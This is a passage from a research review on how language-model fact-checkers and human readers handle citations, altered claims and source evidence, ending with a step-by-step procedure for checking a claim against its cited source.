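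Deng and colleagues conclude that models without special training rely more on memory than on the evidence, but their results only partly support this. A model may keep its verdict because another sentence in the document also supports the claim, and about 32% of FEVER claims had more than one suitable evidence sentence. Leftover evidence could explain much of the first-round result for Qwen and Gemini, because both had almost stopped giving the original verdict by the fourth deletion. This explanation is less convincing for Llama and GPT-4o-mini. As the evidence disappeared, Llama's internal activity also moved closer to its state when judging the claim without a document, which fits the memory explanation.

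The result for ordinary fine-tuning has another possible cause. Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so this model was never trained on an example where that was the right answer. It could have kept choosing between "supported" and "refuted" because those were the only answers it had been trained to give, using cues in the claim as well as memory. Training on documents with and without the evidence fixed the problem with almost no loss of accuracy on FEVER.

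*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the judges received only material written for other claims, so leftover evidence was less likely. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and 63% of those verdicts matched the reference label. A model with 27 billion parameters gave a definite verdict on 21, of which 81% matched. Verdicts without proper evidence were less common than in the first round of Fact-Ablated Evaluation, but they were often right, which makes them hard to notice in an accuracy score.

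### Obscure and recent facts

An automated checker can reject an altered claim about a famous fact without reading the source. For example, a model that has memorized 1783 as the date of the Treaty of Paris can reject 1785. FEVER draws on popular Wikipedia pages, so a good score on it may partly reflect memorized facts.

That knowledge is less likely to cover a detail such as a count of 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which one medical author reported as "42 patients". Both versions sound plausible, so only checking the source can show which is right. A checker that relies on plausibility would tend to accept the altered claim. A model might also read more carefully when it remembers nothing about the subject. None of these experiments sorted claims by how well known they were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

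A model's training data may be out of date. Schuster, Shah and colleagues give the example of the tennis player Simona Halep, who won Wimbledon for the first time in July 2019. A model trained before then might have learned that she had never won. If it relied on that while reading an updated article, it could reject the correct claim that she had won and accept an altered claim that she had not. Altered claims that restore an outdated fact may therefore be especially likely to be accepted.

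As a safeguard, the pipeline in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) changes a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" unless the judge has rated at least one passage as agreeing with the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. This blocks verdicts without evidence, but it gives less protection when the judge misreads a related passage, because the same judge supplies both the verdict and the rating.

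## Whether a citation makes a language model accept a claim

The tests of automated fact-checkers altered claims and evidence but did not vary whether a claim had a reference. Other researchers have tested this and found that naming a source often sways a model choosing between conflicting answers, but adding a reference to a single false claim makes some models more likely to accept it and others less likely.

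### The comparison the question needs

The basic experiment compares a model's responses to the same false claim with and without a citation. For example, "The Treaty of Paris was signed in 1785" could appear by itself and then with a citation to a real history of the treaty.

The experiment also needs true claims. If a citation raises acceptance of true and false claims equally, the model has become more likely to accept claims in general, whereas if it raises acceptance of false claims only, the model has become worse at telling them apart.

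A test that compares a claim with and without a reference must include the source's text in both versions or in neither. Otherwise it mixes the effect of the reference with the effect of the evidence in the text. AuthorityBench and FalseCite, the two largest tests of references, left the text out.

### False claims with real citations

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduced AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts. The prompts pair 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and invented citations. Each claim also appears without a citation, as a baseline. A citation consists of an author, a venue and a year, in a phrase such as "According to [source]". *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) is a different benchmark, which tests whether models recognise authoritative sources.

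A small model, Qwen3-8B, was given whether each claim was true or false and labelled each response as a hallucination or not. A hallucination label should usually mean that the model that wrote the response accepted a false claim or denied a true one.

False claims with real citations are the closest match to altered claims. Khurana and colleagues give each model's results only in a bar chart, but they describe the direction of the change. The hallucination rate was lower with the citation than without it for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, higher for Phi-4 Mini and both Gemma models, and almost the same for DeepSeek V3.2.

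The paper's other results imply that the rate on false claims can't have fallen by more than about 15.6 points in any model. Real citations raised the rate on true claims by at most 15.6 points, and the average over true and false claims rose in every model.

Invented citations had the same mixed effect on how often models accepted false claims. The acceptance rate fell by 6.5 points in Claude and by as much as 13.9 points in Llama, and the largest rise was 4.6 points.

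| Model | False claims, no citation | Effect of a citation on false claims | True claims, no citation | True claims, invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | Fall | 20.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | Fall | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21.0% | Fall | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | Almost none | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | Rise | 12.5% | 22.7% |
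| Gemma 3 4B | 42.2% | Rise | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 21.5% | Rise | 35.9% | 40.6% |

The chart measures these changes from "the no-citation baseline", which in this paper can mean the rate for all claims or for false claims alone. If the baseline is all claims, Claude's fall of 6.5 points from 24.7% would leave its rate slightly above its rate for uncited false claims. Llama's figures suggest that the baseline is false claims alone. The paper reports that Llama's average over true and false claims rose, which would not have happened if the baseline were all claims.

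### Why the error rate rose

Invented citations had a larger effect on true claims, raising the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 points in all seven models. This increase led to the paper's main conclusion, that any citation increases hallucination. That conclusion is based on an average over true and false claims. In Llama, for example, the rate rose 22.3 points on true claims and fell 13.9 points on false ones, for an average rise of about 4 points.

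If the labels do measure acceptance and denial, an invented citation made Claude more sceptical of both true and false claims. Claude accepted about 68% of true claims and 17% of false ones without a citation, but only 53% and 10% with an invented one. Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to "authority pressure", but the invented source endorses the true claim, so a model that deferred to it would give the right answer.

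Other results from the benchmark also fit scepticism better than deference. The prestige of the invented venue made no consistent difference. In most comparisons, citations from the wrong field caused more errors than citations from the right one. For legal claims, DeepSeek's hallucination rate was 7.0% with a legal citation and 35.7% with one from another field. An out-of-place reference may make a model more likely to reject the claim.

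This explanation doesn't fit Phi-4 or the Gemma models, which made more errors on both true and false claims. Khurana and colleagues suggest that models differ because of how they behave without citations. But of the three models that did worse on true claims than on false ones without a citation, one made fewer errors on false claims when citations were added, and the other two made more.

The general-knowledge results are the most extreme and the hardest to interpret. With an invented citation, the hallucination rate on true claims in this field reached 77.9% in Llama and 77.4% in Claude. The real citations are unsuitable too, because these claims come from Wikipedia and have no academic references of their own, so the team borrowed references from science, medicine and law. Across the whole benchmark, half of the citations came from a different field than their claims, so a "real" citation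 exists but is not necessarily about the claim's subject.

The judge's label also combines different kinds of response. The judge may count "I can't find this paper", a sensible answer, as a failure to confirm a true claim. A model that accepts the claim but invents details about the paper could get the same label.

Two people checked 1,500 of the responses. The paper reports 90.7% agreement between them and a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. These figures can't describe the same comparison, because 90.7% agreement on a yes/no label allows a kappa of at most about 0.82. The kappa may instead compare the judge's labels with the human labels. Good agreement there would show only that people apply the label as the judge does, not that the label measures acceptance.

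AuthorityBench is therefore good evidence that adding a reference changes models' responses, but not that it makes them more likely to believe a false claim. The models had no source to check, so the benchmark also can't show whether a citation discourages a model from reading the cited source carefully.

### FalseCite

Results from an earlier dataset, FalseCite, seemed clearer. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected about 82,000 false claims, 47,000 from FEVER and 35,000 made from wrong answers to science questions. They presented each claim in three ways: alone, with a randomly chosen source, and with a source that matched its topic. One claim with a matched source reads "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998."

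| Model | No citation | Random source | Matched source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4.1, the judge, labelled as hallucinated. The rate rose for every model, and most for GPT-4o-mini, where it more than doubled.

The judge could have caused part of this increase. Mao and colleagues told it to assess the claim, not the citation, but it still marked responses as hallucinated when they repeated an implausible citation. Only the cited versions contain such citations, and random sources are more often implausible than matched ones. That would help explain why random sources had the larger effect, which is odd if models are deferring to authority.

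GPT-4.1 also wrongly passed some responses. It passed "The Wall Street Journal reports that the Golden State Warriors play only in California" because the team's home games are there. Its accuracy on a separate test of hallucination detection was 75.2%. FalseCite also contains no true claims, so its results can't show whether models trust false claims more when a citation is attached or respond differently to any claim with a citation.

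### Claims attributed to experts

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 difficult questions in English and four Indian languages. They then asked each question again with an added sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was wrong. Their main measure is how often a model switched to option X on questions it had first answered correctly.

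Across the four models, the switching rate was 41.1% when the sentence named an expert and 12.5% when it said most people had chosen the same wrong option. The table also shows the rates when the sentence described the source as correct 20% or 90% of the time.

| Model | Most people | Subject expert | Correct 20% of the time | Correct 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
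| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.4% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 58.6% |

Some of the switching may be ordinary instability in the models' answers. The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence to each question as a control, but they didn't report how often models then switched to the same wrong option. The missing figure matters most where switching rates are small. Instability can't easily explain the difference between the expert and majority sentences, since both named the same option.

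Following the expert may be reasonable, since the models answered only 49.2% of the questions correctly without a hint and a subject expert would probably do better. When the hint credited an expert with the right answer, the models chose that answer 84.9% of the time. They had to reply with a single letter, so they could not ask for evidence or express doubt, and extended reasoning was turned off where possible.

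These results show that attributing an answer to an expert can change a model's choice. But the expert is unnamed and there is no publication to consult, so the results don't establish how a model treats a citation.

### Source preference and repetition

What a model already knows about a subject can hide the effect of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this by inventing people, places and organisations. They gave 13 open models two tables with different but equally plausible values for one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and asked which value was right.

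The team measured the probability that each model assigned to answer A, first without sources and then with a source named for each table:

> source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

If naming a government agency as the source of table A and a social media user as the source of table B raises the probability that the model chooses A from 0.50 to 0.65, the preference for the agency is 0.15. The team presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favour answers in a particular position.

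All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". The label might have counted against the second table, so the result doesn't show how models treat a claim that simply lacks a reference. When both tables had sources, the overall ranking put government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media users.

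Repetition could reverse this ranking. When the team showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all the models favoured the repeated table. The repetition shifted their preference by an average of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users produced a similar shift of 34 points, but listing both users above a single copy produced a shift of only 6. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of sources.

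Telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. An altered claim copied onto several web pages could therefore outweigh a correct statement from a better source. The experiment used tables and forced choices, so the effect may differ when a model writes an answer from ordinary documents.

### Altered documents with intact references

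A retrieval-augmented model can also retrieve a document that contains an altered claim, such as a Wikipedia article with a changed date and an intact footnote. No published experiment appears to have tested whether that footnote makes the model more likely to repeat the wrong date.

The closest study altered documents but didn't vary their references. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers in which a model gave a fact, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that fact with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. Of the answers that could be classified, between 84.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 98.8% (the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models) followed the altered passages.

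Qwen2.5-7B followed the passages more often when the changes to their dates were smaller. It followed them in 95.4% of cases when the dates changed by 2 to 5 years, and in 83.7% when they changed by 120 to 200 years.

A model that repeats the altered date doesn't always accept it. Answers from the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, often gave the date in the passages but also included the correct one and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Going by the published counts, 224 of its 420 classified answers repeated the altered date without an objection, 140 repeated it with one, and 56 gave only the original date. Answers from the smaller Qwen models almost never included an objection.

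When models gave the original value from memory, they usually still cited a passage, although the passages now contained the false value. An answer could therefore be true but contradict the passage it cited. Like the fact-checkers that gave verdicts without using their evidence, these models could be right without relying on the source.

Testing whether references make a model more likely to accept an altered claim would require two versions of each altered passage, one with its original references and one without. Doing the same with unaltered passages would show whether references also make models more likely to use correct information.

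In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages whose claims had not been altered. The passages in each pair gave opposite answers to a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the researchers counted how often models chose each passage's answer. Adding scientific references to a passage left that rate unchanged or lowered it, while adding a line saying that the text was about the question raised it substantially. The result may not apply to current models, because those tested date from 2023, or to false claims, because the questions had no agreed answer.

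Two newer studies suggest that models often give too much weight to poor evidence in their input. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models could identify fabricated statistics in 76% to 100% of cases when they assessed the methodology on its own. When the same models combined several sources, their estimates were similar whether the statistics were fabricated or valid. Molfetta (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, reports that legal models struggled to tell useful retrieved citations from misleading ones, and that larger models were more prone to this. In AuthorityBench, by contrast, legal claims were the least affected by citations. This may be because retrieved material can give a model a false statement to adopt, whereas AuthorityBench supplied only a reference.

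## Whether readers notice that a source does not support a claim

Readers, unlike most models in the citation experiments, can open a source and compare it with the claim. Their votes on AI answers give a first indication of how much the source's content matters to them. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people put their own questions to two unnamed AI search models and voted for the better answer. The study collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones.

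The team used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from paired contests, and added differences between the two answers:

> log-odds that A wins = strength of model A − strength of model B + β × (normalised difference in a feature)

Answers tended to win more votes when they had more claims that the cited page supported (β = 0.285), and also when they had more claims whose cited page was irrelevant (β = 0.273). Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit lead in supporting citations would win 57.1% of votes, and the same lead in irrelevant citations would win 56.8%. A unit is a step on a normalised scale, not a single citation, so one irrelevant citation doesn't necessarily win as many votes as one supporting citation.

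These two coefficients come from about 780 conversations, not from all the votes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claim-citation pairs, read each cited page, and labelled each pair "support", "irrelevant" or "contradict". It had no label for partial support, so an overstated claim could have received any of the three. When the team inspected pairs labelled "irrelevant", it found some loosely related sources and some claims that "subtly deviate from the source content", so this group includes some altered claims, but nobody counted them.

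The votes don't show that irrelevant citations deceived anyone. Users chose the answer they preferred, not necessarily the one they thought more accurate, and they could have noticed a useless link and still preferred the answer. Longer answers also won more votes (β = 0.334), and they usually contain more claims and more citations, relevant or not. Miroyan and colleagues call the analysis "purely correlational".

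### Trust and random links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust by controlling which answers had them. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were pages that a Google search had returned for the answer, which the team called valid. For others, they were random links from earlier participants' questions.

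Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for demographics, answers with valid citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers with none, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones.

According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but this gain could easily be due to chance. Based on the two coefficients, trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes all the results look more certain than they are.

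It isn't clear that participants noticed the random links. Each citation appeared as a number, and people hovered over one to see its web address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Answers whose random links people had checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, about 0.6 points below answers with valid citations. Even if all 193 checked answers had been among the roughly 870 with random links, a drop of that size would lower the group's average by only 0.13 points, half the observed difference. After someone checked a random link, their trust in later answers didn't fall significantly. Chance differences between the two groups of people may explain part of the gap.

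People who checked citations gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

The results of Ding and colleagues are compatible with those of Miroyan and colleagues. Ding and colleagues used random links from other people's questions, which are usually off topic, and readers may recognize this from the address. The irrelevant pages in Search Arena came from a model's own search, so they were more likely to look suitable. The finding that five citations did no better than one is also compatible with the Search Arena votes. Ding and colleagues attached different numbers of links to the same kind of answer, while Search Arena answers with more citations could also be longer or more thorough.

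### How many wrong answers readers catch

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people catch errors, which trust ratings don't show. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes/no or two-option questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources, and every participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources.

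| Theta's response | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 67.2% | 53 seconds |
| With explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% | 63 seconds |
| With sources | 31.8% | 73.4% | 83 seconds |
| With explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% | 86 seconds |

Sources helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, adding sources increased the share of wrong answers readers caught by 10 percentage points and the share of right answers they accepted by 6. When answers had an explanation, the gains were about 6 and 2 points. The results with an explanation are closer to ordinary AI search, where answers usually include both an explanation and sources.

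The catch rates are low partly because the team chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Shown only the answer, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

In the two groups with sources, most of the wrong answers that participants caught were ones for which they hadn't opened a source. Participants opened at least one source for 154 of the 616 wrong answers, and they caught 37.0% of those (about 57) and accepted the other 63%. They caught 24.2% of the remaining 462, or about 112. Some of these catches must have been guesses, because participants had only two options to choose from.

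Readers can also miss a contradiction between an answer and the explanation shown with it. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered "yes", but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted their answers like this. Participants caught 30.3% of these errors, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent with the wrong answer. The comparison is rough because it involves only three questions with contradictory explanations.

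Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, as they are for an altered claim. But Theta gave the opposite of the right answer, a much larger error than slightly overstating it, and cited its sources for the whole response rather than for a particular sentence.

### How often people open sources

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on a source for 25.8% of the answers that included one. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time. They did not click significantly more often for wrong answers than for right ones. At a click rate of 25.8%, readers would miss about three quarters of the altered claims that can be detected only by checking the source, even if they noticed every alteration when they opened the source.

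People click more when someone is watching. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the click rate was 63.8%.

The 9.8% hover rate that Ding and colleagues recorded reflects a weaker kind of check, because hovering showed only the source's address. Among people who saw one citation per answer, 25% hovered at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. Extra citations may therefore encourage some checking even if they don't raise trust.

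*Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) logged how 372 people used sources while writing a short essay with an AI search tool. The task required them to cite at least four sources, so they had more reason than most users to look at sources. On average, the tool showed each person about 26 citations. Depending on the layout, people averaged 1.2 to 4.5 reading sessions and spent an average of 23 to 69 seconds in total reading sources, with large differences between individuals.

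Survey figures are less reliable because people may not remember or report their habits accurately. In a 2026 Ipsos survey, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 39% of participants clicked at least once. The experiment's 25.8% figure is closer to the survey result, but it is a share of answers, not of people.

Some of the variation between readers reflects how much they check claims in general. Lau, Low and colleagues developed a 13-item questionnaire about how people verify and reflect on AI output (*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2026). People who scored higher checked more often and in more ways, and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a chatbot.

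### Source text beside the claim

Readers consult evidence far more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Written explanations lowered that share, from 83% among people without one to 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

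The study's design, as well as convenience, may explain the high rate. Participants had to decide whether to rely on the AI verdict, and they couldn't judge a document by its publisher because the team had removed the names of the sources.

Participants followed 35.7% of the wrong verdicts and 73.4% of the right ones. Their other option was to "do more research", which they could choose without finding an error. Warren and colleagues also gave every group evidence, so the results don't show how much the documents helped.

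Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of presenting the evidence. They gave 162 people details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and about 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article as a PDF, another saw the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and the third saw an explanation by another AI.

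Because accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance rate but lowers accuracy, the published averages are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught:

> share of errors accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) ÷ 0.60

| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught (estimate) | Correct answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
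| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

Readers shown three passages took 13 seconds less per judgement than readers shown the full article. They also caught more errors, but the seven-point difference is small enough to be chance. They rejected more correct answers too, perhaps because the passages did not always contain all the evidence for a list or summary.

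Readers given the AI explanation were fastest but missed most errors. They caught far fewer errors than readers given the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or the passages (by 1.78). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, because readers of the AI explanation rejected so few correct answers. For AI judges, too, overall accuracy hid a trade-off between catching errors and accepting correct answers.

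These catch rates apply to people who look at the evidence. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had mostly ignored it, so their experiment compares a passage with an opened article. This leaves out the main disadvantage of a link, which is that most users would not open it.

Most of the errors, such as giving the location as Alberta instead of Scotland, were also easy to recognise once a reader found the right part of the article. One was closer to an altered claim, because it kept the subject and direction of the result but changed the measures and numbers. The article reported that feeding predators had cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The false version was that breeding success had risen by 35% and sightings of predators had fallen by 70%. The team did not report how many people caught this error.

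A study by He and Liu found that the layout of sources affected how people used them but had no significant effect on how much they trusted the answer. The study compared four ways of showing each source's title, website and a short extract: in a list that users had to expand, in a card that appeared on hovering, at the end of the answer, and in a sidebar next to the citation. Sidebar users hovered over source cards 33 times on average, compared with 5 times for users of the expandable list, but they spent less time reading sources (52 seconds compared with 69).

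An AI grader also scored the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the expandable list when the tool gave few citations, and higher when it gave many. Based on the published coefficients, the crossover was at roughly 18 citations. He and Liu planted no errors, so the higher scores don't show that sidebar users would catch more altered claims.

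An extract from the source beside the Ebola sentence would save the reader a search, but a hurried reader could still see the matching figure and stop checking.

### Small changes to cited figures

Some of the errors in another experiment were much closer to altered claims. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 90 people ten statements about visits to an online shop, four of which were wrong. One of these gave a ratio of 1,844 between the visits from two countries as "over 2,000". Another gave a figure for visitors aged 45 to 70 that came from an analysis of all ages, a change of scope like those in ForceBench.

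One group saw only the statements, another also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw a citation panel with the steps and results of the analysis. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate).

| Evidence shown | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citation panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

For wrong statements, the difference between the citation panel and no evidence was 3.8 points, or about 3.5 standard deviations. But the panel marked the wrong claim and the conflicting result in red. The experiment therefore shows that people believe a clear warning. It did not test whether they notice an unsupported claim for themselves, as an unmarked panel would have.

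The code group had to find the errors without any marking. Its average rating for wrong statements was close to the midpoint of the scale, so participants were suspicious but far from sure. One participant wrote that "the facts mostly matched the code outputs". More than half of the group had little or no programming experience, so these results may underestimate what readers would notice in plain text. Law and colleagues report ratings, not the share of errors caught, and do not separate the results by kind of error. The session took about 24 minutes, including practice and questionnaires, so the time spent on each statement is unknown.

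An earlier experiment by the same team used ten correct statements and another 90 people. Code raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.44, almost as much as the citation panel, which raised it to 2.55. Of the 30 people in the code group, 17 had no programming experience or were beginners, so evidence that readers can only partly follow may still make a claim look more accurate.

### The missing comparison

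None of these experiments showed readers the same subtly altered claim with and without its original citation. Kim and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of relevant sources, but they used plainly wrong answers. Law and colleagues used small changes but marked them. A direct test would compare altered and supported claims, with and without citations, and record whether each reader opened the source. Some readers would also see the relevant passage beside the claim, with nothing highlighted.

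Such a test would separate readers who never opened the source from those who opened it and missed the difference. Showing the source passage beside the claim could help the first group, but the second might also need a warning about what to compare.

The test would have to be large if the citation's effect is small. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 57% to 60% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 4,200 independent judgements for each version. A difference of ten points, such as Kim and colleagues found for sources without explanations, takes only about 300. They had 308 for each type of response, which was enough to detect a difference of ten points but probably not one of three.

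## How to check a claim against its source

Many of the errors in the earlier experiments got through for simple reasons. Readers didn't open the source, and AI judges accepted a page because it was on the right topic or because they saw only part of it. The following procedure guards against these failures:

1. Copy the exact claim, with enough of the surrounding text to show what it means.
2. List the parts that could be wrong separately.
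3. Get the full text of the cited source.
4. Find the passages that decide each part.
5. Judge each part on those passages alone.
6. Compare the strength of the claim with the strength of the source, as well as the topic.
7. Record the claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or not checkable, and keep the deciding passages.
8. Repeat the check whenever the sentence or the source changes.

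In an invented example, a guide for employers originally read "In a 2021 trial, office workers who took an online sleep course fell asleep about 12 minutes faster." An editor rewrote the sentence but kept the reference, and the guide now reads "Many firms offer an online sleep course. It helps people fall asleep 20 minutes faster, a 2021 trial found."

### Fixing the claim

The citing sentence is unclear on its own because "it" refers to the course in the previous sentence. With the pronoun replaced, the claim to check is "An online sleep course helps people fall asleep 20 minutes faster, a 2021 trial found." *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding miscitations that automates this step when it handles paywalled sources. A model reads the citing sentence with its neighbours, replaces the pronouns and writes one self-contained claim. If three sentences give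 too little context, the model gets five.

Rewriting can also alter the claim. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a checking system that removes authors' names, so a sentence that credits a finding to a 2020 study by Smith and colleagues becomes "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". This turns one study's result into a general statement that a single study may not support. In the sleep example, the checker should therefore keep the words "a 2021 trial found".

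### Whether to split it

The sleep claim has four parts: the trial's date, the effect, its size, and the people it applies to. Researchers disagree about whether a verifier should judge such parts separately.

A verifier that checks a claim as a whole may accept it because the source supports part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring pattern among its errors. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their system, which checks whole claims against single pages of scanned forms, letters and reports. On real citation errors by AI models, it caught every claim that had no support on the cited page. But their published rates imply that it accepted between a tenth and just over a fifth of the 240 claims that the page only partly supported.

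Splitting a claim into parts gives a verifier more chances to reject it wrongly. Under a strict rule, such as the one in *CLATTER* (2025), one unsupported part makes the whole claim unsupported. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported parts and its errors are independent, it will then reject 19% of fully supported claims with four parts (1 − 0.95⁴). Splitting can also produce parts that the original sentence doesn't state. In an example from the *CLATTER* instructions, a sentence about a motorcycle beside "paint chipped doors" yields "the doors are paint".

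When Qian and colleagues added a step that split claims into parts, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model. However, 362 of the 610 bad citations in this test pointed to the wrong page, and splitting adds little in those cases. Only 113 involved partly supported claims, so the result is weaker evidence about altered claims. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Otherwise it can make no difference or do harm.

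A reasonable compromise is to split a claim into parts to locate the fault, but still consider the whole sentence and avoid basing the verdict on a trivial part. In the Wikimedia trial, for example, a note that the source didn't give Sabrina Carpenter's nationality would have been more useful than a rejection.

### Reading the whole source

Suppose the abstract of the sleep trial reports only that people who took the course fell asleep faster than a control group. The size of the effect is in the results section, and the participants' occupation is in the methods section. A program that treated the abstract as the whole paper would find no support for any number, whether or not it was correct.

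*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* warns that reading only a fixed-length opening of a source makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is, though the paper gives no exact figures. The team instead had its verifiers read each passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters, and counted a claim as supported if any window supported it. This method can find evidence anywhere in the text, but it can miss evidence spread across distant windows. It can also accept a claim based on one sentence that a later sentence qualifies.

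Text extraction can also lose evidence, such as the contents of a table or a stamp. Qian and colleagues compared verifiers given only the extracted text with verifiers also given an image of the page. Of 450 claims that people had confirmed as supported, the text-only verifiers wrongly flagged 44% to 49%, while those given the image wrongly flagged 5% to 12%.

Most systems search a long source for the relevant passages. Haan retrieves 15 short extracts by meaning and 15 by keywords, then keeps the best three. Keyword search alone works badly when the claim paraphrases the source. In the *Evaluating and Guarding* study, a standard keyword search ranked the right passage first for 69% of 1,375 questions about research papers. In the quarter of cases where the answer and the passage shared the fewest words, the keyword search did so for 30% and a language model for 53%.

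Selecting passages can also help a model check a citation. Li and colleagues gave models either a whole paper or a few selected passages, with a second stage of reasoning for harder cases. The selective method scored 2 to 26 points higher, depending on the model. But every citation in their benchmark is wrong, so the result doesn't show how often either method rejects a correct one.

### Judging the parts

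A search of the sleep trial for "20" finds the deciding sentence: "After eight weeks, participants who took the course fell asleep 12 minutes faster on average than those on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 4 to 20 minutes)." As in the Ebola example, the altered number appears in the source, but with a different meaning.

| Part of the claim | What the source contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
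| The trial dates from 2021 | The paper gives that year | Supported |
| The course helped participants fall asleep faster | They fell asleep faster than a randomly assigned control group | Supported |
| The difference was 20 minutes | The average was 12 minutes, and 20 is the top of the interval | Unsupported |
| The result applies to people in general | All the participants were office workers | Unsupported |

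Only the cited source counts when checking a claim, even if another trial found a difference of 20 minutes. Qian and colleagues build this rule into their program. It searches nearby pages for a better citation, but finding one doesn't make a failed citation valid.

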